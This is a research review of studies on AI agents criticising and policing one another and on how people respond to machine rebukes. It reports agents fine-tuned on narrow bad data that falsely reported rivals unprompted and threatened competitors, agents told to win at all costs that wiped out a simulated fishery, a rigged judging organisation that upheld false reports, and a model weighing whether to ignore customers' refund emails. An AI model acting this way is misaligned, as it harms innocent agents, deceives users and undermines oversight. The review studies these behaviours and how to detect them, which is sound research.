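Zhang and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an agent reads a challenge to its claim. They wrote five claims and a challenge to each, then had four language models, in ten personas, reply as the person who had made the claim. In some cases the model saw the challenge, and in others it knew at most that somebody had replied. The researchers also varied whether the model received a notification. They counted how many of the 48,000 replies contained a phrase such as "to clarify", "fair point" or "I was wrong".

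All four models used these phrases more often when they could see the challenge. The increase ranged from 7 percentage points for gpt-oss-20B to 42 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4's rate rose from about 8 percent to 41 percent. When GPT-5.4 saw a friendly comment of the same length instead, the rate was 7 percent, so it was reacting to the disagreement and not just to the extra text. Notifications had a smaller effect on most models and made Llama slightly less likely to use such phrases.

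The researchers conclude that the platform's design explains much but not all of the gap between Moltbook and Reddit. Even when it received no notification and could not see the challenge, GPT-5.4 used one of the phrases 2 to 3 percent of the time, while the same phrase search found no direct corrections on Moltbook. Fully separating the platform's effect from the models' would require running the same models on a forum that works like Reddit.

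This is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to correct each other, because platforms are easier to change than models. A marketplace could make the wholesaler's agent read every complaint about its listings before it answers the next buyer. But there were only five claims, and phrases like "fair point" show at most that a model has conceded something. A sycophantic model might concede just as readily to a false report.

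### Words without penalties

Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may respond to sanctions by apologising and promising to do better, and then carry on as before. They propose making the sanction harsher and watching what the agent does. If only the apology changes, the sanction doesn't affect anything the agent treats as important.

None of these experiments runs that test with words alone. The Moltbook experiment gave models criticism without a penalty, but measured only their next reply. In Tzeng and colleagues' simulation, a warning automatically counted as part of a penalty. The gossip system in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* uses words, but they work through the threat that others will stop cooperating with the offender.

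Teo gave the same fine four names ("punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points") and found no consistent difference in contributions. This hints that the moral overtones of a word may have little effect on these models. But the result may not apply to a message that explains what an agent did wrong, which differs greatly from a label on a fine.

An experiment by Bito and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge also describe, suggests the opposite. Language models in a simulated meeting voted on a question with no correct answer, after colleagues argued for the option the models had not first chosen. Five of the six models gave in more often when their vote could affect how others treated them, for example because the ballot was not secret, the vote would count in a performance review, or they would keep working with the same colleagues. No penalty followed, so text about how others might react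 was enough to change a vote, although some of that text described a possible loss and not just disapproval.

Researchers could easily adapt Masclet and colleagues' costless disapproval points to AI agents. They could have agents in some groups criticise each other and agents in other groups send neutral messages of the same length, then compare contributions over 40 rounds or more. They could also let only some agents keep notes between games, to see whether any improvement lasts.

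### Would newer models respond differently?

Most of the language models in these experiments are old. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did their study in early 2025, and Teo's draft from June 2026 uses Qwen 2.5, a family of models small enough to run on the researcher's own hardware. The newest model in the experiments, GPT-5.4, is older than the GPT versions that ran vending machines in Andon Labs' tests.

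Newer models may well behave differently, but it is hard to predict how. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied 48-fold among 25 models. Those models also stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end, whereas Qwen 2.5 generally did not, even when Teo told it that it was the last round. A model that works out when cooperation no longer benefits it may respond to real penalties better than Qwen did. It may also be quicker to ignore criticism that carries no penalty, much as Opus 5 considered ignoring its customers' refund emails in the vending test.

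## Can agents abuse the power to accuse, and what limits it?

Agents that respond to criticism are easier to correct, but false accusations can also do them more harm. Many false accusations will be honest mistakes. When few agents break a norm, even an accurate critic can make more false accusations than true ones. Other false accusations will be deliberate. In simulations, agents have reported innocent rivals to get rid of them, though nobody told the agents to cheat. Recording each accuser's false accusations limits this abuse, but it works better for formal reports than for rebukes.

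### Honest mistakes

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 stock listings, of which 50 (5 percent) are false. It flags 90 percent of the false listings and 5 percent of the honest ones. It will accuse 45 sellers rightly and about 47 wrongly. More than half of its accusations are false, even though it judged about 95 percent of the listings correctly.

The problem is that honest listings are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If *b* is the share of listings that are false, the share of accusations that are right is:

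0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.05 × (1 − *b*))

| False listings | Rightly flagged, per 1,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

Successful enforcement therefore makes accusations less trustworthy. If criticism persuades sellers to be honest and false listings fall from 20 percent to 1 percent, the share of the same agent's accusations that are correct falls from four in five to one in seven.

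An AI judge's record in one setting is a poor guide to how it will do in another, because the share of its condemnations that are right depends on how common offenders are. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, had GPT-5-mini decide which chatbots in a simulation had broken the rules. A more expensive judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with 88 percent of its condemnations, but GPT-5-mini also condemned 18 percent of the chatbots that GPT-5.4 cleared. GPT-5.4 considered 62 percent of the chatbots offenders. If only 5 percent had been offenders and the error rates had stayed the same, just 19 percent of GPT-5-mini's condemnations would have been right.

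For nine out of ten of its accusations to be right when 5 percent of listings are false, the agent could wrongly flag only about 0.5 percent of the honest ones. Requiring a second agent to agree could achieve this. If both agents check every listing, have the same error rates, and make their mistakes independently, both will flag about 40 of the false listings but only two or three of the honest ones. Two agents that run the same model will probably misread the same listings, though, so asking a copy helps much less.

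### Reporting rivals

Ye and Steinhardt were mainly interested in deliberate abuse, and built three environments in which language-model agents compete. In one, each agent advertises a product on social media, and 64 simulated users vote for their favorite post. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake, which starts with 3,000 fish and collapses if fewer than 100 remain. Each environment has written rules based on real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents can report each other, and in the simplest version any report immediately removes the reported agent, which then earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

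Half the agents in each run were bad. The researchers made some of them by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on a limited set of examples of bad advice and insecure computer code. These examples had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reports, but earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in general. The good agents got the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the researchers instructed the bad agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding a hint or an explicit order to misuse reports.

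The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot environments, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, although nobody had suggested doing so. One marketing agent reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Agents trained on 20,000 bad examples filed more false reports than agents trained on 10,000. Adding competitors made no clear difference.

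In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because competitors are interchangeable in the other two environments. A marketing agent can gain votes when any rival disappears, honest or not. In the fishery, an agent that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report that agent in particular.

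This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, since removing an honest fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else. Careless reports were also more likely to name an actual offender in the fishery, where about 70 percent of agents broke a rule at some point, by GPT-5.4's count, compared with 38 percent in marketing. But 62 percent of the chatbots also broke a rule, and false reports were still common among them, so chance can't explain everything either.

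Sharing a resource doesn't guarantee that agents report honestly. In the fishery, agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that they eliminated most of the population within three rounds.

In the marketing and chatbot environments, the simple reporting rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. A platform that used it would have lost many honest members for almost no benefit.

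### Keeping score of accusers

An obvious improvement is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model review the target's recent actions, and removed the target only if the model found a clear violation. This helped in almost every setting. But every report needed a check, and an agent that filed a false report faced no penalty and could try again in the next round.

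They then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This discouraged false reports, but it could also remove honest agents, since both they and the checker make mistakes. In groups of chatbots that included fine-tuned offenders, this rule did worse than removing agents at random.

Their next version gives each agent a reliability score based on its whole record. If the checker has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, then:

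reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the checker investigates only when that score reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. If the reporter's reliability is only 1/3, there is no check until it or another agent reports the same target again. After a check, the suspicion score returns to zero and the record of every agent that contributed to it is updated.

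An agent can exploit this formula by filing two valid reports for every false one, which keeps its reliability at 2/3 indefinitely. In the final version, each false report therefore counts for more than the one before. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Suppose a new marketing agent reports a rival and the checker rejects the report. The agent's reliability falls from 2/3 to 2 / (3 + 3) = 1/3. It now needs six valid reports to recover, because (2 + 6) / (3 + 6 + 3) = 2/3. If it files a second false report instead, its reliability falls to 2 / (3 + 3 + 6) = 1/6, and it needs 18 valid reports to recover.

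| False reports | Reliability, simple formula | Reliability, escalating formula | Valid reports needed to recover, simple | Valid reports needed to recover, escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 8 | 60 |

An agent that files 300 reports could still finish at 2/3 with 100 false ones under the simple formula, but with only nine under the escalating formula.

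The best of these rules removed half as many innocent agents as the rule that acts on every report, at the same rate of correct removals. The next table gives each rule a score for how well it singles out offenders, where 1 is no better than chance. The first three columns cover fine-tuned bad agents, and the last covers chatbots explicitly ordered to abuse reports.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots ordered to abuse reports |
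|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Reliability score with escalation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

No rule was best in every setting. Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that abused reports constantly, because they were soon caught. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings that Ye and Steinhardt tested, so it is a safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

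The score, however, measures accuracy rather than honesty. The agent that rightly condemned 45 sellers and wrongly condemned 47 would end up with a reliability of about 0.01, although it never lied. A platform may well want to ignore such an agent, but where offences are rare, honest critics will lose influence along with dishonest ones.

A discredited agent could also open a new account and start again with a reliability score of 2/3, so these scores need lasting identities. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026), proposes that autonomous agents be required to register and identify themselves, much as companies and cars are. Without something like this, agents could escape escalating penalties by changing their names.

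### When the accusation is only a rebuke

In these simulations, a successful report removed a competitor. A rebuke doesn't, so agents have less to gain from a false one. They can still gain if the rebuke is public. For example, a seller that falsely calls a rival dishonest may win the rival's customers.

Agents can also abuse private messages. In rare cases, Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents threatened competitors with reports or asked other agents to report them. A threat to report can work even if nobody files a report, and then the checker never gets involved.

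Reliability scores are harder to apply to rebukes than to reports. A platform can hold a report until someone has checked it, but a rebuke takes effect as soon as people read it. The target may not correct the record either, since agents on Moltbook rarely returned to answer challenges. A platform could still check a sample of rebukes afterwards, show each critic's record next to its messages, and limit how many people see criticism from unreliable agents. It could also consider whether the critic and the target are rivals, as Ye and Steinhardt suggest for reports. A complaint about the wholesaler deserves more suspicion when it comes from another wholesaler than from a café.

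The base-rate calculation applies unchanged to rebukes, because it doesn't depend on what happens after the accusation. Each mistaken rebuke does less harm than a mistaken removal, but agents might send far more of them.

### Paying monitors to be honest

Another approach is to make honest accusations more profitable than false ones. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where agents pay one token to post and earn tokens by checking other agents' posts. The system picks a volunteer at random to check each post, so an agent can't choose to investigate its rivals.

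If a share *b* of posts break the rules, the checker earns 1/*b* tokens for each violation it finds and nothing for a clean post. When 5 percent of posts break the rules, it earns 20 tokens about once in every 20 checks. That averages one token per check, which is the price of a post, so agents that run low on tokens have a reason to volunteer as checkers. The design doesn't rely on fines, because an agent that owed a fine could leave and return under another name.

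Checkers earn nothing from a false accusation, because they have to provide evidence that anyone can verify almost immediately, such as a copyrighted image. If violations are accidental, agents end up checking every post and no violations get through. No design of this kind can completely stop deliberate violations, because if nobody broke the rules, checkers would earn nothing and stop checking, and breaking the rules would become worthwhile again. Alechina and colleagues prove that the designer can still make these violations as rare as they like.

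For many norms, there is no such evidence. People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is insulting or a listing is misleading. For these cases, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, replace the single checker with a small random committee that decides by majority. Each member's pay depends on whether the others agree. With 5 percent bad posts and a committee of ten whose members each make mistakes 10 percent of the time, the payments in tokens are roughly these:

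| Member's verdict | Committee agrees | Committee disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | −1 |
| Violation | +19 | −1 |

An agent that called every post a violation without reading it would win 19 tokens on about one post in 20 and lose one token on each of the other 19, so on average it would gain nothing. An honest member would earn about three quarters of a token per post after losing tokens for its mistakes. If members make mistakes independently, a majority will misjudge fewer than one post in 6,000.

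Ten copies of one language model wouldn't make independent mistakes, so a real committee of agents could be wrong far more often. The payments also reward agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is true. If everyone else always says "violation", an agent earns the most by saying it too. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge this but expect honest answers to prevail because most participants want the norm enforced correctly. That assumption would be risky in a population like Ye and Steinhardt's, where half the agents are bad. Language models may also not respond to the payments as the theory predicts, since the models in Teo's experiments hardly reacted to fines.

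### Who decides what counts as a violation?

A checker can be right or wrong about a violation only if there is some agreement on what the norm requires. Hadfield argues that groups need institutions to settle this. In a theory she developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast, ordinary members of a group do much of the enforcement, but their enforcement works only if they condemn the same acts. If half the buyers think "in stock" can include goods that arrive on Thursday and the other half call that a lie, a seller can't tell which complaints to heed.

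Small communities can settle such questions by talking. People in larger, more varied communities disagree more often, and they need a recognised body, such as a court, whose answers they expect others to act on. They will keep expecting this only if the body is clear, consistent and neutral. Hadfield and her co-authors want similar bodies for AI agents. Panels of citizens or experts would write standards, publish example judgements and answer questions from agents while the agents work. The café's agent could then ask whether a listing broke the norm before accusing anyone.

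Two recent experimental papers that Hadfield co-wrote suggest that agents need this kind of help. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into simulated places, like a café or a clothes shop, where everyone had to follow an arbitrary, unstated rule, such as which door to leave by. A red X appeared on anyone who broke it. The agents had 200 steps to work out the rule before the researchers gave them new errands. The best model finished its errands without breaking the rule only 55.3 percent of the time. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after their own violations but learned little from seeing others sanctioned.

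Agents can also mistake a group's habits for rules. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer in a group that refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke a hidden norm. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol in every message. Members also used a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", but didn't enforce these habits. The model that was meant to infer the norm concluded that all four were required. Models kept copying habits like these even when the researchers penalised them for it. An agent that enforced such habits would be rebuking others for breaking rules the group doesn't have.

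The rules in both experiments were deliberately arbitrary, and agents may do better with familiar norms such as honesty. But the results are a good reason to state local norms openly, and to rebuke by naming the rule rather than silently refusing, since, as Wynn and colleagues point out, sanctions often don't reveal which rule someone broke.

### How much to leave to peers

*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further than Hadfield and proposes governing agents only through explicit, verifiable mechanisms, with no role for informal disapproval. Human institutions can also count on people's consciences, emotions and concern for their reputations, but the proposal doesn't rely on agents having any of these.

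Letting an institution judge accusations requires a lot of trust in whoever runs it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town whose ten agents belonged to three organisations. One organisation ran the platform, blocked crimes and judged complaints. When it was honest, no crimes succeeded. The researchers then programmed it to cheat. It let its own side commit 71 crimes and upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, but upheld all 55 false reports it filed against innocent agents.

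Those figures mostly follow from the programming, so they show what a dishonest judge can do, not how likely one is. The agents' reaction is more informative. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, even though no complaint had succeeded, and nobody proposed expelling the cheating organisation's agents, though the rules allowed it. If agents don't notice or resist a corrupt institution, people will have to monitor it.

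Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that none of the false reports succeeded when each organisation checked a shared record of events for itself. They work for the company that makes this record system, but they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

Institutions also need someone to report offences. In another of the same team's experiments, agents could report crimes from anywhere in the town but reported only about a third of them. Peers are often the only witnesses when a seller lies, and many lies are too small to be worth a formal case. Another reason Hadfield wants agents to do some of the enforcing is that people behave well partly because others refuse to deal with those who don't. If agents replace many of those others and never object, dishonest businesses will have less to fear.

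Peers can't stop every offender, though. In the experiment on reporting, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. One agent, instructed to create conflict, committed 86 percent of all the crimes. It usually offended again within about an hour of simulated time after a penalty, so criticism from its neighbours would hardly have stopped it.

A sensible division of labor would have institutions define the norms, investigate serious accusations and keep accusers' records in a form that more than one party can check. Agents could then object to breaches they can document. The café's agent has the seller's message and a stock page that contradicts it, which gives it good grounds to tell the seller that the claim was false, but not to warn every other buyer that the seller is a habitual liar.

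## Do people heed disapproval from a machine?

When an agent objects to a person's lie, the person can correct it, get angry or ignore the objection. In field experiments, rebukes from automated accounts have sometimes made strangers behave better online, but the improvements were small and the accounts appeared to be run by people. In a trial where people knew they were talking to a chatbot, some said they wanted to change, but their behaviour did not measurably improve.

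### Critics who looked human

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, looked for Twitter users who had aimed a racist slur at someone else. He checked the profiles by hand and kept regularly offensive users who were either white men or anonymous, leaving out minors and people who seemed to be joking with a friend. About a fifth of the 242 users he selected received no reply. The others each received one reply within a day, reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language.

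Munger called the accounts that sent the replies "bots", but he picked the targets and wrote the message himself. The accounts all had the same cartoon face and clothes, but some had a white man's skin colour and name, and others a black man's. Munger bought 500 to 550 followers for some accounts, while the others had ten at most.

Only the white accounts with many followers made a reliable difference. In the first week, the people they rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than people who received no reply. The difference averaged 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and was no longer statistically significant after two months. More than half of the month's reduction came in the first week (about 1.8 of 3.3 slurs per person). These estimates are rough because each kind of account rebuked only about 50 people.

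About 30 percent of the people rebuked replied to the account, some with more slurs. Among the 84 users who had given their real name or a photo, rebukes from black accounts with few followers led to more slurs.

Every account sent the same words, so people apparently took the message more seriously when it came from someone popular in their own group. An AI agent can't be that person unless it pretends to be human, as Munger's accounts did. He had them post harmless remarks, such as ones about strawberries, because he expected a rebuke to work less well if its target suspected a bot. Only three people accused the accounts of being bots. The experiment is good evidence that a stranger's disapproval can change behaviour, but it provides very little evidence about how people respond to disapproval from machines.

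*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021), a more automated study, found that verbal aggression on Reddit fell after a bot replied to offenders with messages about norms or empathy. The researchers did not assign people to groups fully at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. According to Science in Poland's *Best way to deal with online hate is 'be polite'*, the bot appeared to be an ordinary new user when it joined a forum known for sexist comments.

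*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with less encouraging results. The researchers used software to find Reddit users who had insulted someone between November 2019 and April 2020. Nearly 3,000 of these users received one reply, which the software chose at random from 35 the researchers had written. Some replies were soothing, some were jokes, and some were scoldings such as "stop fighting in here". The accounts that posted the replies had ordinary usernames and a history of harmless comments.

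People who received a reply were just as likely to insult someone in the following week as people who didn't. They posted an average of 1.17 to 1.28 insults, depending on the kind of reply, compared with 1.14 for people who received none. People who were scolded had the highest average, although differences this small may be due to chance. After allowing for earlier behaviour, Hemphill and colleagues found fewer insults among people who had insulted others often, but insults did not become a smaller share of what those people wrote. The researchers conclude that automated replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults, but their results don't fully support this.

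The bots probably also rebuked some people who had insulted nobody. In a test where half the comments were insults, 12 percent of the comments the language model flagged were not insults. That share would be higher on Reddit, where insults are much rarer. The researchers reduced the number of false flags by also requiring that the insulting words apply to "you".

### Replies written by AI

Counterspeech is a reply that tries to make someone reconsider a hateful post. Unlike a fixed message, a reply written by a language model can explain what was wrong with a particular post, so it might be expected to work better. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested this with 2,664 people who had posted hateful messages on X (formerly Twitter).

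Some people received a fixed message, and others received a reply that the language model Llama 3 had written about their post. Messages of both kinds appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, such as damage to a person's reputation. A control group received no reply. The researchers compared what people posted in the two weeks before and after. The replies came from accounts that looked human, and the researchers revealed the experiment only afterwards.

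| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Rise in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | 3.4% |
| Fixed appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | 3.0% |
| Fixed warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | 1.9% |
| AI appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | 9.7% |
| AI warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | 4.5% |

The fixed warning reduced hateful posts by about one per person, but the AI warnings did not reduce them. People who received an AI warning posted about 0.8 more hateful messages than people who received the fixed one. The AI's appeals to empathy made people less likely to delete the original post than if they had received no reply.

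The evidence that AI replies backfire is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three measures. Only two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant: hateful posts fell after fixed warnings, and deletions fell after the AI's appeals to empathy. The rises in toxicity after AI replies could be due to chance. The difference between AI and fixed warnings also stopped being significant when the researchers treated paying subscribers separately. The safer conclusion is that tailoring the criticism brought no benefit.

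Bär and colleagues suspect that people recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived. They may be right, but they did not ask people whether this was so. The replies may also have been worse, since Llama 3 is far behind current models. The only message that helped was the one that hinted at a loss, which fits the view that disapproval works mainly as a warning.

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), AI replies tailored to the conversation and the user could earn higher ratings for persuasiveness than generic ones. But people who rate a reply have usually not just had their own post criticised, so their ratings may not show how the reply affects someone who has. Someone designing a polite café agent could easily make the mistake of choosing the rebuke that onlookers like best.

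A rebuke can also be useful if it affects the audience but not the offender. For example, a reply to a hateful post does some good if it leads fewer people to share the post. *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023) reports a live test of AI replies to tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees, which measured how much other users engaged with the tweets.

### When people know the critic is a machine

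In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) told people that they would be talking to a chatbot. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, they contacted users who had recently had a toxic comment removed. About 12 percent, or 893 people, agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to a private conversation with a chatbot or to a control group with no conversation. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, between August 2023 and April 2024.

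At first, the chatbots asked people why they had written the comment and explained why it was inappropriate, some by telling stories and others by citing the community's rules. Many users found this condescending, so the researchers made the chatbots more casual. The new versions asked what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had done anything online that they weren't proud of.

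| | Asked about the removed comment | Asked about online behaviour in general |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Conversations went better with the gentler approach, but fewer people accepted the invitation, and those who did may have been more agreeable. Some participants felt judged and tended to leave or turn hostile. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Others admitted fault, asked for advice and thanked the chatbot.

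Neither approach measurably changed behaviour. In the four weeks after the removed comment, people who had talked to a chatbot were about as toxic as the control group, and moderators removed their comments about as often. People who reflected on their conduct didn't improve noticeably more than those who were hostile. The most toxic users also tended to have the most hostile conversations, so the chatbots may have prompted reflection mainly in people who seldom caused trouble.

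The result doesn't show that disclosure was to blame. Foote and colleagues had no human critics for comparison, and people may find it hard to change a habit after a short conversation with anyone. The median conversation had three messages from each side. Moderators had already removed a comment by everyone in the trial, including the control group, so the chatbot had to change behavior more than the removal alone did. More capable models might do better, but GPT-4 was already a patient and competent conversationalist, so better conversation alone may not be enough.

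A fairer test of disclosure would send the same message under a human name and a bot's name. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) did this with praise in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they studied 2,442 Reddit contributions and gave most of them a small award, either from an account that looked human or from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the award was the result of a lottery.

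More people wrote back to the human account than to the bot. But praise from either account, including moral praise, did not make people post more. After receiving lottery awards from the bot, people made fewer and shorter contributions, though this result may be a fluke because the analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons. If rebukes work the same way, people will be less inclined to answer criticism from a machine than from a person, but their later behaviour may not depend much on who sent it.

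*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. The result may differ from Munger's because an argument about policy contains reasons, while a reminder not to use a slur mostly shows who objects. "Your stock page shows no oat milk" should be about as useful from an agent as from a person, but "It was wrong to lie to me" may lose more of its force, because it depends partly on whether the seller cares what the speaker thinks.

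People also seem more willing to take a machine's advice before they have done anything wrong, probably because it is easier to change an unpublished draft than to admit a fault in public. Inquirer Technology's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users?* reports a study by the commenting platform OpenWeb in which an algorithm warned people that a comment they were about to post might be offensive. A sizeable minority revised the comment, though some would probably have done so anyway, and others may have wanted only to get past the filter.

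### Do people trust a machine's moral judgement?

People seem to doubt a robot's morals more than its competence. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), people read about a runaway train in a mine. A repairman can let it kill four miners or switch it to a track where it will kill one. He asks his assistant, a human or a robot, what to do.

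The researchers recruited 555 people and kept 71 to 77 for each version of the story. Readers blamed the robot more than the human for its advice. When the assistant advised against switching, for example, blame averaged 5.3 out of 10 for the robot and 3.4 for the human. Readers also gave the robot less moral trust, 3.7 out of 7 compared with 4.5. They trusted both about equally to be capable and reliable.

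These are opinions about an adviser in a story, and no reader had to follow the advice or hear it as criticism of themselves. The researchers also excluded the 39 percent of readers in the robot condition who said that a robot can't meaningfully be blamed. Those readers might have been the most likely to dismiss a robot's moral judgement, or they might have judged its advice on its merits.

A machine may also lose trust quickly when it accuses the wrong person. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) cites a German survey about predictions of loan defaults and repeat offending. Respondents thought human experts got 20 to 30 percent of these predictions wrong, but wanted machines to get less than 10 percent wrong. An agent that is right about only half the sellers it accuses would fall far short of that standard.

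But people may be less angry about the mistake itself. Bonnefon and colleagues also report that discrimination by a machine causes less outrage than discrimination by a person, perhaps because people don't suspect the machine of bad intentions. Self-driving cars, however, attract more blame than human drivers for similar crashes. It is hard to predict which reaction a false rebuke would provoke.

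### Feeling less judged

Foote and colleagues cite research in which people told machines more about sensitive matters because they were less afraid of being judged. A machine has no social standing, and people don't have to worry about meeting it at work the next day. This could make its criticism easier to accept, since people who don't feel attacked have less need to defend themselves.

However, the advantage of a machine that listens may disappear as soon as it starts to disapprove. The participants who called Foote and colleagues' chatbots condescending evidently felt judged, even though they knew they were talking to software.

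If the advantage lasts, it could also make criticism easier to ignore. Oda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less anger, guilt, gratitude and pride in response to a bot's decisions in an investment game than in response to a person's. In Hopfensitz and Reuben's experiment, anger led people to retaliate, while people who felt guilty behaved better later. A critic that causes less anger and guilt might therefore provoke less retaliation but also do less to improve behavior.

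How much this matters depends on what else the target expects. In the four-player public goods game, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping everything. Suppose criticism from a person feels as bad as losing 3 tokens and leads the player to expect a later loss averaging 16, while criticism from a machine doesn't feel bad at all.

| Critic | Sting | Expected later loss | Total | Does keeping all 20 pay? |
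|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who may follow up | 3 | 16 | 19 | No |
| Machine that may follow up | 0 | 16 | 16 | No |
| Person who never follows up | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Machine that never follows up | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

With these illustrative figures, the expected loss affects the decision, but the sting does not. A Reddit chatbot with no power over anyone is in the last row. The café's agent can cancel its order and warn its owner, so a sales manager has a reason to take it seriously even without feeling ashamed.

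### Bots as members of a group

Simulations suggest that agents could improve a group's behaviour by withholding help. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) models a population in which one player at a time can give up something to provide another with a larger benefit. An observer then labels the giver good or bad, and everyone learns the label. Players tend to copy whoever earns more, but a few artificial agents never change their strategy.

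Cooperation rose throughout the population when the agents helped only players with a good reputation. Players with a bad reputation got less help, so selfish players earned less and fewer players copied them. Agents that helped everyone did not raise cooperation, because selfish players took advantage of them. Agents that helped selectively worked even better when everyone always regarded them as good, which real people may not do.

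In other simulations, bots that always cooperate and punish free riders cause ordinary players to start punishing too, and bots that punish cooperators have the opposite effect. Because the ordinary players are also programs, these results can't show that people would follow a bot's example. The simulations also test penalties and lost benefits rather than verbal disapproval.

Real bystanders could instead leave the work to the bot, in which case agents would solve one second-order free rider problem but create another. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed hateful posts, with replies from a chatbot called Civilbot, to people who opposed hate speech but generally kept quiet in public discussions. They mostly found the chatbot credible, though its reasoning was shallow. Good replies could encourage them to speak up or make them feel that they no longer needed to. Bad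 replies put some people off and provoked others into stepping in. The study recorded attitudes and intentions, so it isn't clear which reaction would be more common in practice.

Dealing with bots may also affect how people treat each other. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told 4,171 people whether their partner was a bot or a human, and found that interactions with bots influenced later interactions with humans. Their experiments were about cooperation, but if criticism works similarly, people who get used to ignoring agents might also listen less to one another.

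### Would people stop listening?

None of the field experiments with rebukes can answer this, because each person received criticism only once.

| Experiment | Who the critic seemed to be | Rebukes per person | Time followed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | A person | 1 | 2 months |
| Hemphill and colleagues | A person | 1 | 1 week |
| Bär and colleagues | A person | 1 | 2 weeks |
| Foote and colleagues | A chatbot | 1 conversation | 4 weeks |

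Munger's results did fade, but people may forget a single message after a month. Habituation is a different process, in which the tenth message has less effect than the first. If the 40-round public goods experiment had stopped after round seven, it would not have shown the decline under disapproval.

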